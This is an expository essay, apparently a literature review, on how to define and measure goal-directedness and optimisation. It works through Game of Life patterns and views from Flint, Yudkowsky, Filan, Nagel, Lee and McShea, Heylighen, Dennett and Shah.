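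Krakovna and Kumar suspect that complexity may come closer to what they need. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. This measure usefully penalises an arbitrary list of unrelated boards, but a simple target can still be extremely loose. "Any board whatsoever" has about the shortest description possible, and every pattern achieves it. A property containing only one particular random soup of 20 by 20 cells usually needs about 400 bits, though no target could be narrower. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can work it out for every object. Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the program's running time, is computable, but it still makes "any board whatsoever" one of the smallest targets.

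One reader proposed measuring a pattern's size by the fewest live cells that eventually evolve into it. A block then has size 3, because an L of three cells becomes a block. The reader conceded that this measure doesn't work for infinite contexts.

Another reader suggested borrowing from statistical physics, where a set of states is called a macrostate and its size is measured by its entropy. If all arrangements of the grid have equal weight, the entropy is the logarithm of the number of states in the set. On a finite board, this at least gives larger sets a larger size. But the result depends heavily on the equal weights. On a board of a million cells, only about one arrangement in 2 to the power of 714,000 has at most 5% of its cells alive. Yet under the rule of Life, random boards thin out to about 3% alive, so almost any start leads into this tiny set. The same reader had doubted that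 "death" could be an optimisation target because there are too many ways to be dead, but by his own measure, the mostly dead boards in Life are a very small target.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint considers a similar case, the universe drifting towards maximum disorder. He concludes that it is at best an extremely weak optimising system, because nearly all possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder, so the target is almost as large as the basin.

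### Minimal properties and apparent goals

A measure of size would also let us start from behaviour and look for a goal. Given a pattern p and a context set C, Krakovna and Kumar look for the smallest property that p achieves from every context in C, which they call the minimal property. They relate this to a behavioural objective, the goal that a system appears to pursue, judging by what it does in a given set of situations. Every property for which p is robust within C is a possible behavioural objective, and the minimal ones are the simplest.

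They use cardinality for their examples. For an eater with gliders approaching on the one lane that works, they give {p} as the minimal property. For a still life among other still lifes that it doesn't disturb, every context leads to a different final board, so the minimal property has as many members as C and amounts to "everything stays as it was".

But the eater's minimal property isn't unique. Suppose C contains only gliders that start at least 25 cells back on the right lane. Each passes through the state in which the glider is about to hit the eater. That state alone forms a one-member property, which the eater achieves from every context in C. By cardinality, "a glider is about to arrive" is as good a candidate for the eater's goal as "the eater is alone".

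Requiring the trajectory to fix the property eliminates the first candidate, because the glider doesn't stay where it is. If every trajectory ends in a loop, the minimal property under this stricter requirement is the set of states in those loops. That seems a good reason to prefer fixing when looking for apparent goals. But then every pattern that settles down has a behavioural objective, so having one doesn't set goal-directed patterns apart. Only comparing the objective with the range of contexts could do that, and the comparison again requires a measure of size.

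### Optimisation in bits

The best-known measure of optimisation is older than Flint's definition. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of outcomes by preference. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take the logarithm:

bits of optimisation = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

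MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, give the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is 2/8 and the score is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. Halving the fraction adds one bit. A property P has only two ranks, inside and outside, so a pattern that achieves P scores −log₂ of the fraction of states in P.

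An objection to Flint's definition applies here too. Suppose a world has ten cells, each alive or dead, and its rule leads every starting state to the same final one. That state is one of 1,024, so the system scores ten bits. Now add 20 cells that the rule sets to dead at every step and that affect nothing else. The final state is now one of about a billion, so the score rises to 30 bits. Adding more of these cells raises the score without limit. For the same reason, a program that only sets a variable to zero scores eight bits if the variable is eight bits wide and 64 if it is 64 bits wide.

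Requiring the simplest adequate description of the system might not solve the problem, because observers could still disagree about which description that is. Yudkowsky offers a better answer by allowing outcomes to be weighted by their probabilities in the absence of optimisation. The dummy cells would be dead anyway, so they add nothing to the score. If the default is what random boards turn into, ash on a large Life board scores almost nothing for the same reason.

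The score, however, depends on what we put in the pattern's place. If we replace an eater with dead cells, the glider flies on and no eater appears, so "the eater is alone" has probability zero and the score is infinite. A block on an otherwise empty board gets the same infinite score for existing. If we fill the hole with random cells instead, the score depends on how densely we fill it. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls finding the right default distribution essentially the entire problem. The essay *Meaning & Agency*, which a commenter quotes under the sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, argues that to construct the default, one has to forget the agent but keep the rest of one's knowledge, which requires knowing where the agent is. The essay therefore treats the measure as a check on agents already found, not as a way of finding them.

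Yudkowsky also saw the problem of trivial targets. If a coin gives a random-looking string of 30 heads and tails, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that string. He answers that stating what the mind wants, and how powerful it is, should shorten the total description of what we observe. Naming the string as a goal takes about 30 bits and saves about 30, so the description gets no shorter. A goal that we state once and that predicts the outcome in a thousand different contexts can save many more bits than it takes to state.

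Of the proposals so far, I find this the most convincing defence against contrived targets, because it favours targets that are both narrow and easy to state. It also needs Yudkowsky's second condition, that there is no better description that leaves out optimisation. A coin that always lands heads fails this condition because "it always lands heads" is enough to describe it. The stray cells in Life fail it too, because "isolated cells die" is enough. Yudkowsky grants that whether a better description is available depends on who is predicting.

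### What a better measure would have to give up

*Optimisation Measures* (2023) asks whether there could be a theory of optimisation like Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures information in bits whatever the message is about. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider a finite set of outcomes, a default probability distribution d, the distribution a that results from acting, and a utility function u. They want a number for the optimisation in going from d to a, and they list seven requirements:

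1. Small changes in d, a or u should not make the number jump.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant should not change it.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities should not change it.
4. It should be zero if expected utility stays the same.
5. It should be higher for an action with higher expected utility.
6. The score of a random mixture of two actions should be the same mixture of their scores.
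7. The measure should be interesting and not weird.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove that a measure satisfies the first six requirements if and only if it is the expected utility under a, with the zero point chosen so that the default distribution has an expected utility of zero, and with a unit that may depend on d and u. They had hoped to get beyond expected utility, but the first six requirements lead back to it. They call the result "moderately strong evidence" that the seven can't all hold. It isn't quite an impossibility theorem, because the seventh requirement is informal and some clever choice of unit might still be interesting.

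Yudkowsky's measure violates the first, fourth and fifth requirements. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the worst and the best has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, which doesn't record that the middle one is nearly as good as the best. An earlier attempt to include utilities, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, measured every outcome relative to the worst. Its score changes if one adds to the list a terrible outcome that never happens. (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that this can make the score arbitrarily small, but by their formula it approaches Yudkowsky's score as the added outcome gets worse.)

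Scott Garrabrant, another agent-foundations researcher, proposed a measure that gives up the sixth requirement. When an action raises expected utility, its score is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution d that would have raised expected utility at least as much. Any change beyond this minimum adds nothing to the score. The size of a change from d to another distribution q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of d(x) log₂(d(x)/q(x)) over all outcomes x. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove that this measure, with a matching term for losses, meets the first five requirements.

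However, this measure is a poor fit for robust patterns. If success and failure are equally likely by default, raising the chance of success to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and raising it to 99% scores 2.33. At 100% the score is infinite, because the formula divides by the probability of failure, which is now zero. This happens whenever failure is possible by default, so two patterns that always succeed get the same infinite score even if one has a far harder target. Swapping d and q in the formula gives certain success a score of −log₂ of its default probability, which is Yudkowsky's measure again.

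Another proposal needs no default distribution and compares runs of the system. Suppose a thermostat removes 1% of a room's deviation from the desired temperature at each step. If the room starts slightly warmer, about 37% of the extra warmth is left after 100 steps. If the thermostat is instead forced to behave exactly as it did in the undisturbed run, all the extra warmth remains. The score is minus the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first remainder to the second, here about 1, so it measures exactly the correction that depends on the thermostat's response.

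So far, this measure is supported by worked examples but no theorem. In one example, a system that settles to a single resting point gets a negative score, so convergence is not the same as optimisation under this measure. In another, the two differences temporarily have opposite signs, so their ratio is negative and has no real logarithm unless one takes its absolute value. The measure also relies on arbitrarily small changes, which are impossible in the Game of Life, and someone must still decide which part of the system is the thermostat.

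### Bottle caps, livers and Go players

The bottle cap in Krakovna and Kumar's table comes from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, a post by the AI researcher Daniel Filan. Filan (2018) argues against definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. Under these definitions, a bottle cap would be optimising for water in the bottle, because the bottle would soon lose its water without it. Filan regards this as absurd, because the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in. He admits that Yudkowsky can avoid this objection, since a cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser.

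His second example is his own liver, which is too complicated to be excluded for being simple. It would be odd to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance, even though he would earn no money without it and it is hard to imagine anything else it could do that would make him much richer.

Flint replies that the capped bottle has no basin larger than its target. The water stays inside if it starts inside, but a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. He declines to answer the question about the liver, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. He says the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. One commenter under Filan's post instead compared the cap with a superintelligent cap that had its own manufacturing arms. Both would stay on the bottle, but the superintelligent cap would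 do so in a much wider range of surroundings, including hostile ones.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan shows that the same test can also miss real optimisers. He imagines himself playing the board game Go well while the Go master Shin Jinseo stands unseen behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances of winning, so the test doesn't count him as optimising for a win, even though he is trying to win.

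Filan thinks Flint's definition gets this case right. Krakovna and Kumar's does too, provided that Filan wins from every context in the set, but it would classify an empty chair the same way. When the master is present in every context, anything in Filan's place is robust for winning. We could exclude the chair by asking whether the result depends on what occupies the place, but Filan fails that test and the liver passes it. It is better to include contexts without the master, because the chair loses in those.

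### Doing nothing superfluous

In *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram asks how one could tell that somebody had set up a cellular automaton for a purpose. He suggests checking whether it does much that is irrelevant to that purpose. In the extreme case, the automaton would be the minimal system that achieves the purpose.

His examples are automata on a single row of cells, where each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Under rule 254, a cell is alive at the next step if any of the three is alive. Under rule 30, it is alive if either its left neighbour is alive, or at least one of the other two is, but not both. Here are the first five rows from one live cell, with time running downwards:

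```
rule 254       rule 30

....O....      ....O....
...OOO...      ...OOO...
..OOOOO..      ..OO..O..
.OOOOOOO.      .OO.OOOO.
OOOOOOOOO      OO..O...O
```

The patterns produced by rule 254 and rule 30 both grow by one cell on each side at every step. If the purpose is uniform growth, rule 254 is the more plausible design, because rule 30 also produces an irregular interior unrelated to that purpose.

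This criterion helps exclude loose targets, as the requirement that the property be small was also meant to do. A pattern that explodes into debris achieves "more than 20 cells are alive", but most of what it does is irrelevant to that. But the criterion still allows modest targets. A block is the smallest still life, so it is minimal for keeping something alive for ever.

Wolfram himself notes that traditional engineering doesn't come close to producing minimal systems, though he expects more advanced technology to come closer. The verdict also depends on the purpose. Wolfram points out that people use rule 30 to generate sequences that appear random, and for that purpose the irregular interior is the useful part.

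## How did philosophers and biologists define goal-directed behaviour?

The idea of identifying a goal by an outcome that stays the same under varied conditions is much older than the work on the Game of Life. In 1943, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tied goal-directed behaviour to negative feedback in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. With such feedback, signals from the goal correct the system's course. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, by the biologists Lee and McShea (2020), gives the example of a homing torpedo that follows a ship's noise. When the ship turns, the direction of the sound changes, and the rudder moves to bring the torpedo back on course.

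Feedback answered an old objection to explaining behaviour by goals. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, scientists in Newton's tradition found it almost mystical that a goal, which does not yet exist, could influence the present, because causes come before their effects. A torpedo that uses feedback to steer towards a sound responds only to the sound reaching it now.

The philosophers who took up this idea wanted to define goal-directedness without using "goal" or "intention". Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls their approach the system-property theory, a name he takes from Ernest Nagel. On this theory, whether a system is goal-directed depends on what it is like now, not where it came from. A system that arose by accident can have a goal, and a weapon can be organised to kill innocent people even if its designer didn't intend it to. The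 theory suits the Game of Life, where gliders emerge from random soup without a designer.

### Variancy, matching and compensation

Richard Braithwaite's 1953 definition is the closest to Krakovna and Kumar's. Braithwaite takes a system, an event that starts its behaviour, and a type of outcome, Γ. The surrounding circumstances, or field conditions, determine what follows the event. The variancy is his term for the set of all field conditions that lead to Γ, and the behaviour is plastic if this set has more than one member.

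If we replace the system and its starting event with a pattern p, the field conditions with a context c, and Γ with a property P, the variancy becomes the basin B(p, P). The main difference between the two definitions is that Braithwaite needs only two contexts in this set, whereas Krakovna and Kumar want the set to be large and the property to be restrictive.

Gerd Sommerhoff had proposed a stricter condition in 1950, which he called directive correlation. When a gun tracks an aircraft, for example, the aircraft's current position influences both where it will be in ten seconds and, through the tracking mechanism, where the gun will point then. The gun scores a hit only if these two later quantities match. They are directively correlated with respect to a hit if they match and would also have matched had the aircraft started elsewhere within a certain range. That range corresponds to C and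 the hit to P, but Sommerhoff also requires the system's behaviour to vary with its surroundings, whereas a pattern can be robust for P within C while behaving identically in every context.

Nagel added the condition that when a change in one part would by itself take the system out of its goal state, changes in other parts make up for it. His standard example, described in Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays close to 90%. If the animal drinks, the kidneys remove water faster, and if it sweats, the muscles release more water into the blood.

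From this tradition come the two usual signs of goal-directedness. In Tugby's wording, a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves it from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It is persistent if, for disturbances within a certain range, it makes compensatory changes that keep it on course for the outcome. A disturbance here is something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. Each sign combines two requirements, and the context definition covers only some of them:

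| Requirement | Counterpart in "robust for P within C" |
|---|---|
| Plasticity: the outcome follows from different starts | C has several members, and p achieves P from all of them |
| Plasticity: the system can take alternative paths | None, since only the arrival in P matters |
| Persistence: the outcome follows despite disturbances | C includes embedded perturbations, but not external ones |
| Persistence: without compensation, the outcome would fail | None |

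The requirement in the last row would have helped Krakovna and Kumar. It doesn't count a distant stray cell that dies by itself as a disturbance, because the block would survive without doing anything. The eater does compensate, by regrowing the cell that a glider kills. But it is hard to say what "without compensation" means in Life, where the rule determines the response. We would have to intervene to keep the cell dead, much as the thermostat measure in the previous section forced the thermostat to ignore the extra warmth.

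Apart from compensation, the two signs largely coincide in a deterministic system with a complete description, because a disturbance amounts to starting the system from a new state, as Kosoy argued against Flint. Lee and McShea likewise disregard the nature of the disturbance and treat persistence as the tendency to move towards the goal from any point.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from every side, and returns there after any push that doesn't send it over the rim. By the usual reading of the two signs, it is both plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. The same is true of a pendulum that comes to rest. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem and follows a series of attempts to solve it.

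Nagel's solution was to require independent variables, meaning that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. He didn't make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau tries several readings:

| Extra condition | Why it fails, according to Bedau |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature |
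| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | It admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath |
| These forces also act in coordination | It excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond only to the blood and not to each other |
| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent of each other | It excludes most real goal-directed systems, whose corrections match the disturbances |
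| They are independent except where the system itself links them | It admits the marble, because the link disappears when someone shatters the bowl |

The last condition came from Nagel's reply to a critic. Nagel had in mind the governor of a steam engine, whose arms spread as the engine speeds up. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the link between them is a feature of this particular machine, not a law of nature. Bedau replies that the shape of the bowl is likewise a feature of a particular object.

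These conditions help even less in Life. Any cell can start a run alive or dead regardless of the others, so every pattern has as many independent variables as cells. When a block recovers a lost cell, its parts even seem to compensate for one another, but nobody took this recovery to be goal-directed.

Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to do without values. If he is right, no behavioural test can find goals in Life, since neither the state nor the rule makes one outcome better for an eater than another.

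One could instead accept that the marble has a goal. Nagel thought that the term would then apply to nearly everything and become superfluous. Bedau adds that a faulty system would have the wrong goal, the state its fault makes it return to. He also rejects the suggestion that a system has a goal only if somebody cares about the outcome. He argues that undiscovered forms of life surely have goals that interest nobody, and that caring where a marble comes to rest doesn't give the marble a goal.

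### A bacterium and a fingertip

Flint places the ball near the weak end of a scale rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. Lee and McShea tried to build such a scale. They noted that decades of work had produced no agreement on necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness, so they instead measured systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

Their measure of persistence is

persistence = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

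where N is the number of moves a system makes, G is the number that take it closer to the goal, and R is the chance that a random move would do so. A random mover scores about 0, and one that never moves away from the goal scores 1. On an open line, R is one half. On a grid it depends on the position: if the goal lies straight ahead along a grid line, only one of the four possible moves leads closer, so R is one quarter.

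For plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, fit a straight line with slope S, and take 1/S. A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and scores 1. They had good reason to depart from Nagel's meaning, because on an unbounded line or grid even a random walk eventually reaches the goal from every start. Reaching the goal from many starts is therefore weak evidence of goal-directedness. The context definition has a similar problem, because it allows a trajectory any number of steps to achieve P.

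Lee and McShea first used other researchers' recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them increased steadily towards one end. They divided the channel into bands and recorded each bacterium's position every half second. In one band near the middle, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) went towards the higher concentration, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Persistence was between 0.03 and 0.05 in most of the channel. Plasticity was 0.714 for reaching one arbitrary line in the channel and 0.502 for reaching another, closer to the high-concentration end.

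In their second demonstration, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid of 17 by 9 points. Over 40 searches, the person first felt the warmth at an average of about four grid units (10 cm) from the source. Persistence was 0.44 between one and two units from the source and 0.09 between eight and nine units. Plasticity was 0.176.

These numbers don't show that the bacterium seeks its goal more directly than the person. Lee and McShea acknowledge that the set-ups differ too much for such a comparison. They also measured the finger's path in grid steps but its starting distance in a straight line, so even a perfect search along a diagonal would score only 0.71. They still cite the contrast between the two experiments as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. Their thought experiment supports that claim better. Someone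 who zigzags towards a goal in tiny steps, nearly all of which bring him slightly closer, is persistent but takes a very long path.

The plasticity score also excludes failures. Lee and McShea counted only bacteria that reached the line during the recording, so the score measures how direct the successful paths were. Robustness, by contrast, depends on how many contexts lead to success, however long it takes.

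The measures also don't solve the problem of the marble. If the bowl contains enough honey to stop the marble overshooting, it moves closer to the bottom at every step along the shortest path, so it scores 1 on both measures, higher than the bacterium and the person. This doesn't contradict Lee and McShea, who say that their scores cannot identify which systems are goal-directed.

### Attractors far from equilibrium

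In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. He argues that this explains the features of goal-directedness that earlier authors had listed.

One feature used to define goal-directed behaviour is equifinality, which *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* defines as achieving the same result whatever the starting conditions. Within a basin of attraction this is true by definition, because every state in the basin leads to the same attractor. Plasticity follows because the system can reach the attractor by different routes from different starting points, and persistence follows because the system still reaches it after any disturbance that leaves the system in the basin. Concerted action, in which several parts contribute to one end, fits too, because an attractor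 is a condition of the whole system that its parts have to reach together.

A marble in a bowl has all these properties except being far from equilibrium. A system far from equilibrium, such as a living body, needs a continuing flow of energy or matter to stay as it is, whereas a marble at the bottom of a bowl does not. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Heylighen justifies the restriction to systems far from equilibrium by saying that people would not intuitively see a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed.

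López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object in *A Matter of Time* that returning to an attractor cannot be sufficient for agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. Heylighen's condition alone doesn't exclude flames or hurricanes, since both depend on a flow of energy.

Heylighen's research group in Brussels, CLEA, therefore uses a stricter definition. In *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a system counts as goal-directed only if it has to act to maintain itself and succeeds even when something disturbs it. Convection cells, the circular currents in a liquid heated from below, are far from equilibrium but do not qualify, because a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy them. The group doesn't yet know how large a basin of attraction has to be, a question that also troubled Krakovna and Kumar.

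Cool and colleagues object that the energy condition also excludes too much. They study Lenia, a cellular automaton in which cells can take any value from 0 to 1 and some patterns travel while keeping their shape. These patterns meet many of the classic criteria, but Lenia has no overt energy variable. The objection also applies to the Game of Life, where live cells appear and disappear without using energy. If we apply Heylighen's condition literally, no Life pattern can have a goal.

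*A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas) describes self-organising processes far from equilibrium that produce the conditions that keep one another going. The energy condition is part of the explanation in a theory of how purposes arose in nature. As a general definition of goal-directedness, though, it seems too narrow, because it excludes Lenia for lacking a physical quantity, regardless of how its patterns behave.

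It would be better to say what the marble lacks without mentioning energy. Requiring constant activity would distinguish a marble at rest from a travelling Lenia pattern, which keeps rebuilding itself, but it would also include the blinker and exclude the eater, a still life that changes only when something hits it. Cool and colleagues suggest placing all systems on one spectrum according to the complexity of their attractors and basins, with the ball in the bowl at the simple end, but leave open whether this could yield a measure.

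They also find that equifinality can be partial. After a disturbance, a Lenia pattern may recover its shape but travel in a new direction, so it is equifinal in shape but not in heading. The context definition covers this case because "has this shape" and "has this shape and this heading" are different properties.

### Goals that nobody reaches

All these definitions start from systems that reach their goals, but a system can pursue a goal that it rarely or never reaches. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. One of his examples, from the 1943 article, is a machine with poorly damped feedback that keeps overshooting its target. Flint's square-root program also overshoots if it subtracts the whole slope at each step instead of one thousandth of it. From a first guess of 1, it goes to 5, then to −455, and then further away at each step. The same happens from nearly every other first guess,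 so the basin is almost empty, although anyone who read the code could tell what the program was for.

Lee and McShea recall an objection by the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who pointed out in 1959 that people have searched for things that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. A nonexistent object cannot send signals to correct a searcher's course, so goal-directedness cannot require feedback from the goal. The context definition doesn't require such signals. "The searcher has the Grail" is a property even if no Grail exists, but its basin is then empty for everyone. The definition therefore cannot distinguish between a person seeking the Grail, a person seeking the stone and a person who is asleep.

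When success is possible, a natural reply is to appeal to what would have happened in other circumstances. Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. We can say its goal was to catch a mouse because it would have caught one had one appeared. Claims about robustness are also counterfactual, since C can include contexts that never occur. But the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream had one appeared, so the same test makes cream its goal as well.

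Tugby compares this reply with attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen under certain conditions. The simplest version says that a thing is fragile if it would break when struck. Philosophers have found three kinds of counterexample to such definitions, and Tugby finds matching cases for goals:

- A fink removes the disposition just when the test begins. A wire is live, but a device cuts the power the moment a conductor touches it. Similarly, the cat's owner might offer it salmon as soon as the mouse appears, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse.
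- An antidote leaves the thing as it is but blocks the result. Boron rods prevent a chain reaction in uranium by absorbing the radiation. For a bird of prey, the antidote might be confusing shadows cast by its quarry.
- A mimicker produces the result without the disposition. A foam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a noise when struck, and someone who hates the noise tears it apart. A bird that always wounds its prey and never kills it behaves as if wounding were its goal.

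Adding "provided that nothing interferes" does not repair the definition. Nobody can list everything that might interfere, and if interference means whatever prevents the outcome, the definition requires only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of anything.

The same trick works on the context definition. Every p is robust for every P within the basin B(p, P), so a claim of robustness is informative only if we choose C without first checking where p succeeds. If we choose C this way, finks and antidotes cause no contradiction. If an approaching glider sets off a second one that destroys the eater, the eater is not robust within any set containing that context. However, the definition identifies only what a pattern achieves in the contexts we picked, not what its goal is.

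One of the newer proposals Tugby mentions, by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, is that a thing has a disposition if it would show the result in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Unlike the context definition, this gives partial credit for succeeding in only some cases. But the answer can depend on which cases are counted, just as the block's success rate depended on which positions of the stray cell we counted.

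Tugby thinks past attempts at a definition of this kind have gone badly enough to justify trying something else, though he doesn't claim that one is impossible. Some philosophers now regard dispositions as real properties, or powers, that explain what a thing would do rather than consisting in what it would do. Goal-directedness could then be a power of complex systems that shows itself in plastic and persistent behaviour. A power is directed at its result whether or not the result ever occurs, so a system that never reaches its goal can still be directed at it. How plastic and persistent a power must be is still an open question, and with a low threshold nearly every power would count as goal-directed.

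In Life, the state and the rule already determine whether p would achieve P from any given context, and a power would not change that. It could only add a fact about which of the many properties p achieves is its goal, and no run of the board would reveal that fact. Tugby concedes that it is not entirely clear whether his account can accommodate goals that are impossible to achieve, such as finding the Grail.

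## Can a goal be read off behaviour alone?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explains goals without appealing to powers, as Tugby does. On Dennett's account, a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as though it had them predicts its behaviour well. Shimi, Campolo and Collman (2021), in *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, describe the three approaches to prediction that Dennett distinguishes:

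- The physical stance relies on what the system consists of and on the laws of physics.
- The design stance relies on what the parts are for, as when an engineer treats a circuit as a set of logic gates.
- The intentional stance attributes beliefs and goals to the system and predicts that it will act rationally on them.

Dennett applies the intentional stance even to thermostats, but he suggests that moving to a higher stance is justified only if it makes predictions more accurate or easier to make.

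In Life, the physical stance is never wrong, since anyone who knows the state can apply the rule. The intentional stance can improve on it only by requiring less computation. "The eater will get rid of that glider" correctly predicts the board 106 steps ahead without computing any of the steps. But "gliders on this lane disappear when they reach the eater" predicts the same board with just as little computation and without mentioning a goal.

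Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg turned this kind of comparison into a calculation in 2018. For a given path through a small grid world, they computed the probability that it was produced by an agent with a goal rather than by a device that simply maps past inputs to actions. They gave simpler explanations a higher prior probability. According to the literature review, their method classified running in circles as device-like and going straight to a particular zone as agent-like.

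### Two programs that play the same game

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives an example in which behaviour alone doesn't seem to show whether a program has a goal. Two programs play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and uses minimax, working through the possible continuations to pick the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position (at most 3⁹ = 19,683, since there are nine squares). Both programs make exactly the same moves, but only the first seems to be trying to win.

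If we reverse the winning rule so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, but the table keeps producing the old moves and loses to almost anyone.

In ordinary games, the moves of both programs fit several goals, such as "win under whatever rules apply", "get three in a row" and "follow this table". The reversed game rules out the first goal for the table and the other two for minimax. Behaviour in one context therefore does not determine the goal, and behaviour in further contexts narrows the possibilities but never to a single goal. A table with a second set of entries for the reversed game would also pass this test, and a table could be extended in the same way to cover any finite list of rule changes.

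To describe this case in terms of contexts, we have to include the rules of the game in the state. Let P be "the game is over and the program has not lost under the rules in force". Both programs are robust for P within the contexts with ordinary rules, but only minimax remains robust when we add contexts with the reversed rule. The rule in Life never changes, so a comparable test there can vary only what is on the board.

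A commenter objected that somebody must have compiled the table with a goal in mind. Shah agreed that some goal distinguishes the table's moves from the other possible ones, but pointed out that the program need not contain that goal.

### Behaviour or structure?

In 2020, Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness is behavioural and not structural, so two systems that behave alike in every situation are equally goal-directed, whatever their source code. The code may help us predict what a system will do in a new situation, but then it is evidence about behaviour and not part of the definition. The context definition is also behavioural, since it depends only on what follows from c(p) and not on how p is organised.

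Another researcher replied that two generally intelligent systems could hardly behave alike in every situation without thinking in basically the same way. The exception would be an infinite lookup table, which the researcher said nobody will ever encounter. Letting that case shape the concept, on this view, would be like rejecting a rocket engineer's notion of length because it breaks down near the speed of light. The critic also cited AlphaGo, a program that plays Go by searching through possible games, using a trained network to evaluate positions. The network also plays well without the search, and an onlooker would struggle to tell the two apart, but knowing which one is playing helps to predict its moves in unfamiliar positions.

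Shimi conceded that the case was less settled than he had assumed, and that complex properties of a system have historically been hard to compute from its behaviour alone. The AlphaGo example doesn't refute his thesis, because the two versions do behave differently in some positions. It shows that the tested contexts may not include the ones that matter.

Shimi, Campolo and Collman then collected the features that other researchers associate with goal-directedness. The context definition requires none of them outright, and only one in part:

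| Feature in the literature review | Does "robust for P within C" require it? |
|---|---|
| Not every utility function counts as a goal | No, P can be any set of states |
| Explaining the system by its goal predicts it better than a mechanical explanation does | No, it makes no such comparison |
| The system adapts to changes in its surroundings and still pursues the goal | Partly: P must follow in every context, but p need not adapt |
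| The system takes distant consequences into account | No, achieving P at step zero is enough |
| The system achieves its goal efficiently | No, it may take any number of steps |

Shimi later added that they don't claim all five are necessary or equally important. The first two would be the most useful additions, because they address the contrived targets that caused trouble for Krakovna and Kumar.

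*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) gives both a behavioural account and an account of internal structure, and explains the difference by analogy with finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each symbol it reads, while a nondeterministic one may have several and accepts a string if at least one possible path ends in an accepting state. For every nondeterministic automaton, there is a deterministic one that accepts exactly the same strings, so nobody can tell which type an automaton is from the strings it accepts.

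However, the deterministic version can be far larger. Suppose a machine should accept a string of zeros and ones if the tenth symbol from the end is a one. A nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states for this. A deterministic one has to keep track of the last ten symbols, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Because the nondeterministic description is much shorter, a machine with this behaviour would be "behaviourally" nondeterministic in the post's terms. It is still "mechanistically" deterministic if it contains the 1,024 states of the deterministic automaton.

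A system is behaviourally goal-directed if goals help to explain what it does, and mechanistically goal-directed if we can divide it into a goal and a process that optimises for that goal. The minimax program is both. We can't single out any part of an eater's seven cells as a record of its goal, so it seems to fail the mechanistic test however well it does on the behavioural one. The post conjectures that the two kinds of goal-directedness occur together for sufficiently complicated goals in sufficiently diverse environments, but doesn't prove it.

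### Every region of a Life board is optimal for something

Dennett's account requires goals to be useful for prediction, because it is easy to attribute a goal to a system, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows. The paper considers systems that produce an output and receive an input at every step, with finitely many possible inputs and outputs. Attributing a goal to such a system means specifying a success signal and an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of success in that environment.

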